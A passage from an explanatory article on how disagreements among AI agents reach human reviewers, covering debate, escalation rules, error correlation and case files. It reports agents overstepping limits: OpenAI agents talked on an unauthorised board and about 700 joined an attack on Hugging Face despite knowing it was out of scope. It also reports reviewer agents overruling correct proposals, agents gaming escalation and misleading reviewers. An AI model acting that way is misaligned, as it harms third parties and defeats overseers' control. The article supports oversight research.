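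| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% | 64.0% | 79.6% |

Debating teams scored lower than isolated ones in all six rows, although Llama's differences are small enough to be chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as much text. When agents instead read reasoning about unrelated problems, Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard, higher than after a real debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic, but reasoning about the actual problem should have been at least as useful.

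Qwen and Llama agents mostly conformed. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time, and 77.2% of the time even when each saw only two colleagues. Moving towards a majority can help. During these debates, Qwen agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and gave up 12.9% of right ones. But the teams ended with higher agreement and lower scores than isolated agents. Agreement of 90% was a poor sign of reliability, since the team was wrong on almost four problems in ten.

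Ministral failed differently on GSM-Hard. After reading each other's reasoning, its agents abandoned correct answers 70% of the time, compared with only 14.8% on the multiple-choice questions. Agreement fell as they switched to different answers, and the debating team did worse than a single agent giving one answer. The extra text seems to have disrupted the model's calculations on GSM-Hard, and its low conformity there did not prevent the errors.

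A team can also fail to choose a correct answer that one of its members has given. At least one Ministral agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, but the team submitted it for only 20.7%. For Llama on the multiple-choice questions, the figures were 69.3% and 45.0%. A person who saw all ten answers might have corrected some of those failures if she could tell which answer was right. The agents' stated confidence wouldn't have helped her much, because Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents were extremely overconfident in every condition and that debate made confidence a worse guide to correctness.

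On each of Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, the model that conformed most lost the fewest correct answers and the model that conformed least lost the most, even though they call conformity the strongest predictor of these losses. One possible reason is that strong conformity eliminates correct minority answers before the final round, which leaves fewer for the vote to discard. If so, a team can score well on this measure because its dissenters had already switched to the majority's answer.

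The paper claims these results only for identical small models without assigned roles. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour among forecasting agents organised in other ways. In one case, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a third, agents trying to align their forecasts anchored on a midpoint. Single cases can't show how common such failures are, but all three produced an answer that looked settled.

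### When a reviewer may overrule its colleague

A designer can give one agent the final decision instead of letting agents debate as equals. Ali (2026) tested this in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each task offered seven options. The correct one was the best for everyone overall among those that respected a limit protecting one of the parties. A reviewing agent received another agent's proposal and all the task information, then recommended either the proposed option or a different one.

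When the recommendation automatically became the decision, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The damage depended on the reviewer's authority as well as its judgement. Ali applied the same recommendations under a rule that let a reviewer replace a proposal only if it correctly showed that the proposal breached the protected limit, and all the correct proposals stayed in place. But this narrower rule also blocked improvements to proposals that respected the limit but weren't the best available.

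Ali then let reviewers choose explicitly between keeping the proposal, replacing it and escalating the case. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of 48 proposals that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. In 288 reviews, neither model escalated once. Escalation was arguably unnecessary because the reviewers had all the information they needed to work out the answer, but many of their decisions were still wrong. A company that relies on agents to recognise when a person should decide may therefore receive very few escalations.

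### About 1,200 agents and no arbiter

The agents in these experiments exchanged messages only in the ways the researchers had arranged. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cyber-security tasks and intended each to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate without permission on a shared message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had its own task and history, plus whatever it read on the board.

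The first messages were mostly questions and requests for help. An agent would give its own name, the name of the agent it was addressing, and the label it would check for a reply. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand times.

About ten hours after one agent had set up the board, another arrived with the same task and a much larger budget and asked for the first agent's notes. The first agent sent a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer noted that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning specific pieces of work to other agents, eventually sending out hundreds. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Later, during the attack, other agents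 took over coordination and assigned agents to separate "lanes".

METR's figures suggest a looser structure than the sprawling hierarchy with a new boss described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its share started closer to a fifth and fell to about a twentieth as other coordinators appeared. Nobody had appointed any of them. The successor had a larger budget than its predecessor and held the predecessor's notes, which may have been enough for other agents to accept its assignments.

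As the agents built shared tools, they also adopted norms with names such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP. METR says these norms helped them manage shared infrastructure and avoid interfering with each other. At face value, the norms divide some of an arbiter's work among the agents, since an owner decides what happens to a tool and a hold or a veto prevents a clash before anyone has to rule on it. METR adds that coordination wasn't always effective and that the agents sometimes came into conflict. This is to be expected because a veto settles a dispute only if the other agents accept that its issuer had the right to make it, and no one above these agents could confirm or deny that right.

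OpenAI had also instructed each agent to work only on its own task and to solve it in one permitted way. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope. Yet of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They expected the work to help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR also reports that some may have mistaken other agents' assignments for instructions. One researcher suggested that earlier training in collaboration could explain this, though METR didn't investigate it.

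The confusion about authority extended to the analysis. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the transcripts, and one of these agents suggested that a malicious act was less concerning because the agent responsible had the board's approval. The board consisted of other agents with no authority to approve anything.

For days, the agents also worked on the false belief that an automated scorer would read their work logs and reject any result they had reached in the wrong way. They had inferred this from a published paper about the test, but OpenAI's version had no such check. The founder's messages to its successor included this mistake along with accurate findings that saved the successor work, and the successor organised large projects around the mistake. Hundreds of agents could discuss the question without getting closer to the truth, because they all relied on the same paper. People at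 OpenAI could have corrected them immediately, but the agents had strong reasons not to ask.

Anyone can post a claim on a message board, and each reader has to decide whether the matter is settled, so a board isn't the kind of shared record that would have helped here. Readers can mistake repetition for confirmation. When the founder saw others posting, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own messages had prompted them.

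Outside intervention, rather than the agents' own conventions, seems to have ended the activity. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face then locked out the rest. METR warns that its AI analysts made errors and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, so there is better evidence that the conventions existed than of how well they worked.

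### Which failures leave something to arbitrate

A person can settle a disagreement only if she learns about it. Some of the failures in these studies are more likely than others to produce two incompatible claims that someone could notice, but each can happen with or without producing them.

| Failure | Visible disagreement if | False consensus if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Agents hold different facts and reach different conclusions | All lack the same fact, or the agent that has it doesn't pass it on |
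| Undefined terms | Different meanings lead to incompatible figures or plans | Agents accept the same sentence without comparing what they mean |
| Stale state | At least one agent has the current record | All work from the same outdated record |
| Deference | A dissenter keeps its answer | The dissenter adopts a wrong majority answer |
| Unclear authority | Agents issue conflicting orders or claim the same tool | Everyone accepts a wrong decision from an agent with no right to make it |

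When information is missing, the outcome depends on which agents have it. The agent that withheld the username requirement and the supervisor that didn't ask never contradicted each other, and the problem eventually appeared as a failed login. The false belief about the scorer was harder to notice, because every agent lacked the same fact and no failed attempt revealed it.

Undefined terms may cause less trouble between copies of one model than between the agents and a person. METR saw agents understand very terse messages that seemed to contain too little context to make sense, perhaps because the agents ran on the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks. The investigators, however, first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Agents from different suppliers, or with different instructions, can't count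 on understanding each other so easily. The retailer's two agents gave different stock figures, which at least exposed the problem. If both had told the customer only that the product was "available", one meaning delivered and the other meaning inspected, nobody would have noticed until the order was late.

In the July incident, technical resets returned agents to an earlier point in their own history, leaving them with stale state. Their messages stayed on the board, so an agent could in principle read there what it no longer remembered. An agent that checks the board can easily find a mismatch. Without an outside record, a reset agent would continue confidently from the old state.

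Deference is the failure an arbiter is most likely to miss, because it removes the disagreement. In the Qwen debates, an alarm triggered by disagreement would have gone off less often after the discussion than before it, even though the discussion left the team less accurate than agents working alone. Recording each agent's first answer, before it reads the others', would preserve evidence of the disagreement, but it wouldn't help if all the agents had made the same mistake from the start.

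When it is unclear which agent has authority, their disagreement is usually recorded, but the system may treat it as settled. In Ali's tests, every replaced proposal was a recorded disagreement between two agents, and under the broad rule the reviewer's choice took effect without anyone asking which agent was right. Similarly, the retailer's sales agent might overwrite the purchasing agent's stock figure. The log would contain both entries, but the stock page would show only the sales agent's figure.

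## Choosing which disagreements reach a human

A company that records its agents' claims can find many disagreements, but it shouldn't send all of them to a person. Some aren't important enough to justify the person's time, and in others the person would do no better than a fixed rule. The company also has to look for errors its agents agree on, because these won't show up as disagreements.

### When a person's time is worth spending

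A case should go to a person when the expected loss she would prevent exceeds the value of her attention plus the loss from delay. To apply this rule, the company first has to know the default, meaning what would happen without her. For example, the agents might follow a provisional rule, or one might overwrite the other's figure.

Let p be the probability that the default is right, q the probability that the person would decide correctly, and L the loss from a wrong decision. The expected loss is (1 − p)L without her and (1 − q)L with her, so involving her reduces it by (q − p)L. The cost of attention, A, is the value of the working time she spends on the case. The cost of delay, D, is what the company loses by waiting for her decision. The company should escalate the case if (q − p)L is greater than A + D.

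Suppose the retailer's agents disagree about the stock of a slow-selling lamp. By default, the website shows the lower figure until the evening count corrects it. The default is right 70% of the time, the stock manager would be right 95% of the time, and a wrong figure costs $20 in lost sales. Delay costs nothing because the website can show the lower figure while she decides. Asking her would save an average of $5 in lost sales but take ten minutes of her time, which cost $8, so the agents should use the default without asking her.

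Now suppose the purchasing agent wants to cancel the last order of Christmas stock and the sales agent wants to keep it. The supplier can't reinstate a cancelled order or take back a delivered one, and a wrong choice either way loses $10,000. The default, which is to cancel, is right 70% of the time, and the manager would be right 90% of the time. Asking her would therefore reduce the expected loss by $2,000. It would cost $348, of which $48 is for an hour of her time and $300 is the supplier's charge for holding the order overnight, so the case should go to her.

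Irreversible cases tend to qualify because nobody can limit the loss afterwards. But however large the loss, the manager would prevent nothing if she would also be right only 70% of the time, or if her ruling arrived after the supplier's deadline.

Escalating the lamp dispute can be worthwhile if the agents disagree because they define "available" differently. If the same dispute would come up 200 times a year and one ruling would end it, the manager would prevent $1,000 of losses for little more than $8. A program that assessed each case separately would never escalate it, so the company should group disagreements by cause before applying the rule.

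The company can estimate p and q from past cases in which someone later learned the right answer. Disagreements about definitions or about which goal to choose may have no right answer, and the estimates are then little more than informed guesses. A guess is good enough when the benefit is several times the cost, as it is for the Christmas order.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule extends an idea from character recognition. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analysed a classifier that could reject a character instead of naming it. The classifier should reject a character when the probability of its best answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how serious errors and rejections are.

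*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold of this kind for language-model agents. An agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. This is the same as the retailer's rule, except that it assumes the person is always right and combines attention and delay into one cost.

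*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which concerns a junior AI agent that can pass work to a senior one, also allows for the reviewer's mistakes. Once the junior has finished its work, the threshold is the reviewer's reliability minus the cost of escalating as a share of the loss from an error. For the lamp, the threshold is 95% − 8/20, or 55%, so a default that is right 70% of the time can stand. For the Christmas order, it is 90% − 348/10,000, or about 87%, so a default with the same 70% accuracy should be escalated.

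A reject option passes on a case that is hard for the model, even if it is equally hard for a person. Learning to defer also estimates whether a person would do better on that case, by learning from past decisions where the model does better and where people do. For example, the stock manager may know no more than the agents about whether a supplier will deliver on time, but she may be the only one who knows what "available" is supposed to mean. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research pairs one model with one human and learns the rule in advance from labelled data. That makes it hard to use for disputes without a correct answer to learn from.

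When human time is limited, a case can pass the rule and still not be worth reviewing, because the same time could prevent a larger loss elsewhere. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) criticises existing work for neglecting the limit on human time. Suppose the manager has one hour left. The Christmas order would take the whole hour and save $1,700 after the supplier's fee. Twelve five-minute cases would save $200 each, or $2,400 in total, so she should review those instead.

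Researchers have built such limits into the deferral rule in different ways. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) caps the number of cases each expert receives in each batch, because a workload that averages out over a month may still be more than an expert can handle on a particular day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy vary with workload, so q for the next case depends on how many cases the person has already handled.

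### Two agents and 1,000 decisions

None of this helps with a case that nobody notices. The simplest way to catch disagreements is a program that compares the agents' answers and flags every mismatch. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) recommends using disagreement between models to pick out likely errors for a more expensive check, such as human review. Some writers also treat agreement as a sign that it is safe to proceed. In *Why consensus is not verification*, a Thomson Reuters article on AI advisers for executives, Engelland (2026) writes that when the advisers agree, "that's your green light", but also warns that models' errors are highly correlated.

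Suppose two agents answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 10 questions. Each will be wrong alone on about 90 more, so they will disagree about 180 times. When both are wrong, they give the same answer, so a human who sees only disagreements will miss those 10 errors. If the agents instead share 60 errors, each is wrong alone on only 40 questions. They then disagree 80 times, and the human misses 60 errors.

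| | Independent errors | 60 shared errors | Better agents, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's error rate | 10% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Disagreements | 180 | 80 | 80 |
| Silent errors | 10 | 60 | 2 |
| Agreed decisions that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The last column shows why a falling disagreement rate is hard to interpret. A drop from 180 disagreements to 80 could mean that the agents now make fewer than half as many errors, or that they make just as many but have become more alike. The manager's workload falls by the same amount either way. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), which compares how two models label web pages, therefore uses disagreement to measure how much work reviewers will have, not correctness.

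### How often models make the same mistake

Error correlation measures how much two agents' errors coincide. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases. In the example with 60 shared errors, it is 0.56, because the agents share 50 more errors than chance would produce and could share at most 90 more.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same average correlation (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68) among three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better response in 400 pairs with known correct answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, where average accuracy was only 71%, the correlation was 0.60.

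Companies often hope to avoid shared errors by choosing models from different families (groups of models that share a developer or design). In several recent comparisons, this helped only a little or not at all. One of them, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), tested 15 current models from nine families on questions that a program could grade. Another, *Hidden Clones* (2026), compared 17 models that answer questions about images.

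| Source and task | Correlation within families | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: judging pairs of responses, six leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen: mixed mathematics, science and general knowledge | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*: questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Hossain and colleagues' within-family figure comes from only three models, all Gemini. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had 15 models estimate unknown quantities, also found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditing model from a different family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was meant to complement.

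When two agents are both wrong, their disagreement still flags the error unless they give the same wrong answer, so it also matters how often they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Free-form answers leave more room to differ, but *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that when several models got a mathematics question wrong, they converged on one wrong answer 53% of the time.

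Shared training material probably explains some of this overlap, but models seem to share habits of response as well as beliefs. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of random characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D, the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35, even though the strings gave no basis for choosing.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide to model diversity than the developer's name. They collected answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and used a file-compression program to measure how similar the patterns in each pair of models' texts were. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. The 20% of pairs with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs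 with the most similar patterns. Differences in the meaning of the texts predicted almost nothing. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that choosing agents this way makes a team more reliable.

A weaker model also makes different errors, but it produces many false alarms. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, and the small models were right about 66% of the time. On those averages, two leading models would disagree on about 65 decisions in 1,000 and leave 48 errors undetected. A leading model paired with a small one would disagree on about 350 and leave 36 undetected. The manager would have more than five times as many cases to review, and three-quarters of the undetected errors would remain.

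Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between different models was the best available way to choose among twelve candidate solutions on every benchmark that wasn't too easy, and the gain depended on the models making different errors. The models in all these studies also answered prepared questions, usually from the same text. Agents with separate records might share fewer errors, unless they all rely on the same outdated document.

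### Checking decisions that nobody disputes

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz contrast two ways for the United States Congress to supervise government agencies in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In a police patrol, Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's activities for violations. With a fire alarm, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on activities nobody objects to.

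Disagreement between agents can alert a person to a mistake only if at least one agent has a reason to object. When both agents make the same mistake, neither has a reason to object, so an organisation also needs a person to check a random sample of the decisions on which the agents agreed.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) combined the two methods to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models read each entry, and a program accepted their answers if they matched and sent them to a person if they didn't. A second pair of models with its own human reviewer repeated the process. An ambiguous source can still mislead both the models and the person. In a test on one page, a name was printed as "Taibout", with a line-break hyphen in the middle. Claude and Qwen both misread it as "Taitbout", and the program accepted their answer. The second pair disagreed about the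 name, but the reviewer also chose "Taitbout". The two results matched, so the error reached the final text.

Yi later checked 60 randomly chosen fields on which two models had agreed and found no errors. Even if 4.9% of all such fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors one time in twenty. In general, when n random checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Yi had calculated that fewer than 1 in 250 accepted fields would be wrong, assuming the models err independently. Confirming that would take about 750 checks without an error, or more than 60 hours of work at five minutes each.

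A smaller sample can still show whether the agents have improved or merely become more alike, and 50 checks are usually enough. In the 1,000-decision example, the agents disagreed on 80 decisions and agreed on 920. Of those 920, 2 were wrong if the agents had improved and 60 if they had only become more alike. If 60 are wrong, a random sample of 50 has only a 3% chance of containing none of them, compared with about 26% for a sample of 20. If only 2 are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain neither about 89% of the time.

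The checker must not share the agents' errors. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a second model confirmed all 40 judgements it reviewed, but the sample was too small to rule out a disagreement rate of 7%. The paper does not call this result verification, because two models may make the same mistake. At the retailer, the checker should count the boxes or open the delivery note before she reads the agents' conclusion.

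An organisation can also direct some checks to places where silent errors are more likely. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) asked a model the same questions in two languages. Of 11,401 matching pairs of answers, 225 were wrong, and comparing the answers could not have revealed any of them. The paper proposes starting the review with the pairs whose reasoning differs most, though one of its three measures of similarity gave inconsistent results. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) has people review questions on which all the models contradict the official answer. A retailer could do the same when both agents report 400 units and the shared record shows zero. Targeted checks should supplement the random ones, because only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many silent errors remain.

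### Signs that the wrong cases are reaching the person

Many systems let an agent decide when to escalate. Its threshold, the confidence it needs before acting alone, can vary widely between models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on hotel bookings, loan applications, offensive comments and film preferences. Each model was given the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for the case, made its own prediction, and then chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini tended to act once accuracy passed about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano once it passed about 91%. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that its estimated threshold was above 100%. Models were also overconfident in about two-thirds of the conditions, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

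If the threshold is too high, the person spends most of her time confirming what the agents would have done anyway. If it is too low, few cases reach her, and complaints and random checks turn up costly errors that the agents could have referred to her. The average value of her reviews is a poor guide to setting the threshold, because a few valuable cases can hide many that weren't worth her time. Borderline cases are more informative, because when the threshold is well placed, the loss she prevents by reviewing them roughly equals the cost of the review. The company also has to send her a few cases that narrowly miss escalation, to learn about those.

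Telling a model the relevant costs can help it decide when to escalate. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and let it reason for longer, the share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 87%. About one choice in eight was still wrong, so where the company can estimate the quantities in the rule, having ordinary software make the comparison is safer.

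Low confidence shouldn't be the only trigger either. In the medical system described in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), agents often requested human review while reporting high confidence. Most of the requests made with confidence above 90% concerned cases the system had rated as high or critical risk. This fits the rule, because even a small chance of error can justify a person's time when the potential loss is large enough.

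An agent that never escalates may have met no difficult cases, or it may have failed to recognise them, as with the two reviewer models in Ali's tests. The company can find out which by planting cases that plainly need a person, such as conflicting instructions from two managers of equal rank. If the agent settles these itself, the company shouldn't rely on it to escalate real ones.

Agents may also escalate too much or too little because of how the company rewards them. If an agent loses points for errors but isn't penalised for taking up the manager's time, it does best by escalating every doubtful case. An agent that earns points for finished tasks does best by not escalating, since a case that waits for a person is unfinished. Training or selection on those scores can produce either behaviour without the agent planning it. A sudden change in the number of escalations after a change in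 scoring, with no change in the work, suggests that the scoring is the cause.

The default can create a similar incentive. If disputed stock goes to whichever agent reserved it first, the web-shop agent gains by reserving early and saying nothing, while the wholesale agent has nothing to lose by appealing every time. The company would then see the wholesale agent raise nearly all the disputes, even though each one involves both agents. An agent can also gain from delay, for instance if the stock stays reserved for it until the manager rules. Its escalations will then cluster just before deadlines and continue even though it usually loses. The company can find disputes that agents don't report by comparing the reported ones with the conflicting claims in the agents' logs.

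## Giving the human enough to decide on

A person who has to settle a disagreement between agents needs a case file, a short document that states the question and sets out the evidence. Without one, the retailer's stock manager might receive only an alert that reads "Conflict: 400 or 0?" and have to reconstruct the case herself while a customer waits. If the evidence doesn't make the answer obvious, the company can also have the agents advise her, argue against each other, or work together to find where they disagree.

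### What belongs in a case file

The file should open with the exact point in dispute, phrased as a question the reader has the authority to answer. For the retailer, that question is "Do delivered goods count as available before inspection?", not "Is it 400 or zero?"

Each agent's claim should come with the record behind it and the record's timestamp, so the manager can check the claim and notice if the record is stale. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, measured how much the source matters to model judges. In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about building costs and answered that they didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The same judge flagged the answer when it also saw the passages, because one passage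 listed a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. On a benchmark of factual claims, adding the source raised the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their scores on sound and faulty text, where 50% is chance) from below 59% to above 77%. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for a missing source.

The manager doesn't need every document in full. In the same experiments, judges that saw only the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as judges that saw all of it, and judges missed more errors when the source was mixed with ten irrelevant documents. A file can quote the few lines that matter and link to the rest. Software should pick those lines, since an agent has an interest in which ones the manager reads.

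The file also has to list what each agent is about to do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, describes a review bundle that replaces the chat transcript. It contains the proposed change, the conditions that must hold first, the completed checks, a plan for a small-scale trial, the steps for reversing the change, and pointers to the evidence. A person choosing between two agents' changes needs these details for both. She also needs to know the deadline and what happens by default if she misses it.

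A case file should say who can undo an action, until when, and what would remain afterwards, because the label "reversible" isn't enough. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tools into five classes of reversibility. A reviewer went through 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and the reviewed class matched the draft class for only 75. The differences depended partly on who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might already have seen the result.

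Finally, the file needs some evidence that the agents neither wrote nor selected, because an agent can mislead a reviewer using only true statements, by leaving out whatever counts against it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a record never use the word "verified" on its own. The record should also name the checker, the evidence, and how separate the checker is from the agent that acted. If the manager read "Verified by the purchasing agent from the delivery note", they would know that nobody had checked anything new.

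It's less clear whether the file should recommend a verdict. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, has a template for human reviewers that contains the disputed exchange, the tools' outputs, the state of the system before and after, and the verdicts and confidence of two model judges. Those verdicts could mislead the reviewer. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a single false preliminary note that appeared to come from an authority. The judges used tools to collect decisive evidence, yet the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. People may be less suggestible than these models, but the company can easily avoid the risk by showing the manager any recommendation only after she has recorded a first view.

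Someone or something has to assemble this information for the reviewer. In a user study of approval screens, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that showing reviewers the evidence accounted for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. Adding a summary of what the action would lead to seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further and speed up decisions, although the estimates were uncertain. Because reviewers then have to trust the summary as well, the paper requires it to link every claim to evidence and mark every gap. It leaves the question of whether reviewers would notice a wrong summary to later work.

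### The retailer's file

At ten o'clock, the file on the original dispute might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do delivered goods count as "available" before they pass inspection? |
| Purchasing agent's claim | 400 available. Source: delivery note, 8:40, "400 units" |
| Sales agent's claim | 0 available. Source: warehouse count, 8:00 |
| Pending actions | Purchasing agent: change the stock page to 400. Sales agent: email the customer that the product is out of stock |
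| Deadline | 10:10, when the customer expects a reply. Without a ruling, the lower figure applies and the email goes out |
| Undoing the actions | Stock page: the web team can restore the old figure within a minute, but would have to cancel any orders placed in the meantime. Email: the sales agent can send a correction, but the customer may have bought elsewhere |
| Independent evidence | Warehouse worker's count, 9:50: 400 boxes on the dock, all unopened. Inspection schedule: 11:00 to 12:00 |
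| Missing | No written definition of "available" |

The worker's count rules out an error in the delivery note. If the manager decides that only inspected goods are available, she can use the schedule to tell the customer to expect stock at noon, a reply that neither agent had proposed.

### Separate advice, debate and the search for a crux

Even a complete file may not be enough for the human to decide. Suppose the retailer's agents disagree about cancelling the Christmas order because they forecast demand by different methods. The manager might read both forecasts and still not know which method suits a seasonal product. She needs the agents to explain why they chose their methods, and the company can organise this in several ways.

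In the simplest arrangement, each agent makes its case without seeing the other's, and the manager compares the two. Researchers call this double consultancy. In plain consultancy, the manager hears from only one agent.

In a debate, each agent defends a fixed answer and attacks the other's. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They argued that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, so a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an answer might still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. They left open whether people would understand the debates.

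*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cooperative alternative called disagreement resolution, a five-step procedure that draws on human mediation. Its central idea is the crux, the disputed premise, step or sub-question that accounts for the difference between two arguments.

1. Each adviser answers the question alone and gives its reasoning.
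2. Each then reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says which side has the stronger argument, or that neither does.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The advisers repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
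5. A judge reads both final positions and checks whether the reasoning holds together. It can accept an agreement, choose between the advisers, or reject both.

One of the paper's puzzles asks for an intermediate result in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. GPT-4o answered 6, from 3 + 3. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, from (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The crux is whether 6 can lead to 24 using all four numbers. GPT-4o's attempt, 3 × 7 + 3, uses only three of them and never produces 6. A judge can check this without being able to solve the puzzle. In the debate, GPT-4o had to keep defending 6 for five rounds, whereas disagreement resolution would have let it concede.

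Some of the conflicts on a list won't matter, so a useful test for a crux is whether either agent would change its answer if it lost the point. The two forecasts may use slightly different sales figures for last year, for example, and correcting them might change neither agent's answer. But if the agents also disagree about whether November's sales predict December's, and the sales agent would cancel the order if it were convinced that they do, the manager has a question worth taking to an expert.

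### An experiment with 620 disputed questions

Jiang and colleagues compared the procedures on graduate-level multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. They had two advisers answer each question independently and kept the 620 questions on which the advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 formed one pair of advisers, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking formed the other. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no people took part. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks and judges.

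| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge unaided | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always siding with the stronger adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Comparing the procedures with the unaided score makes them all look better than they are, because an unaided judge chooses among all the options, while a judge with two advisers can choose between their two answers, one of which is always right in this test. Picking one of those two answers at random would score 50%. Debate did no better than chance, and disagreement resolution beat chance by 12 points.

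Jiang and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the judge's accuracy. In simplified notation,

accuracy ≈ aR + dSq

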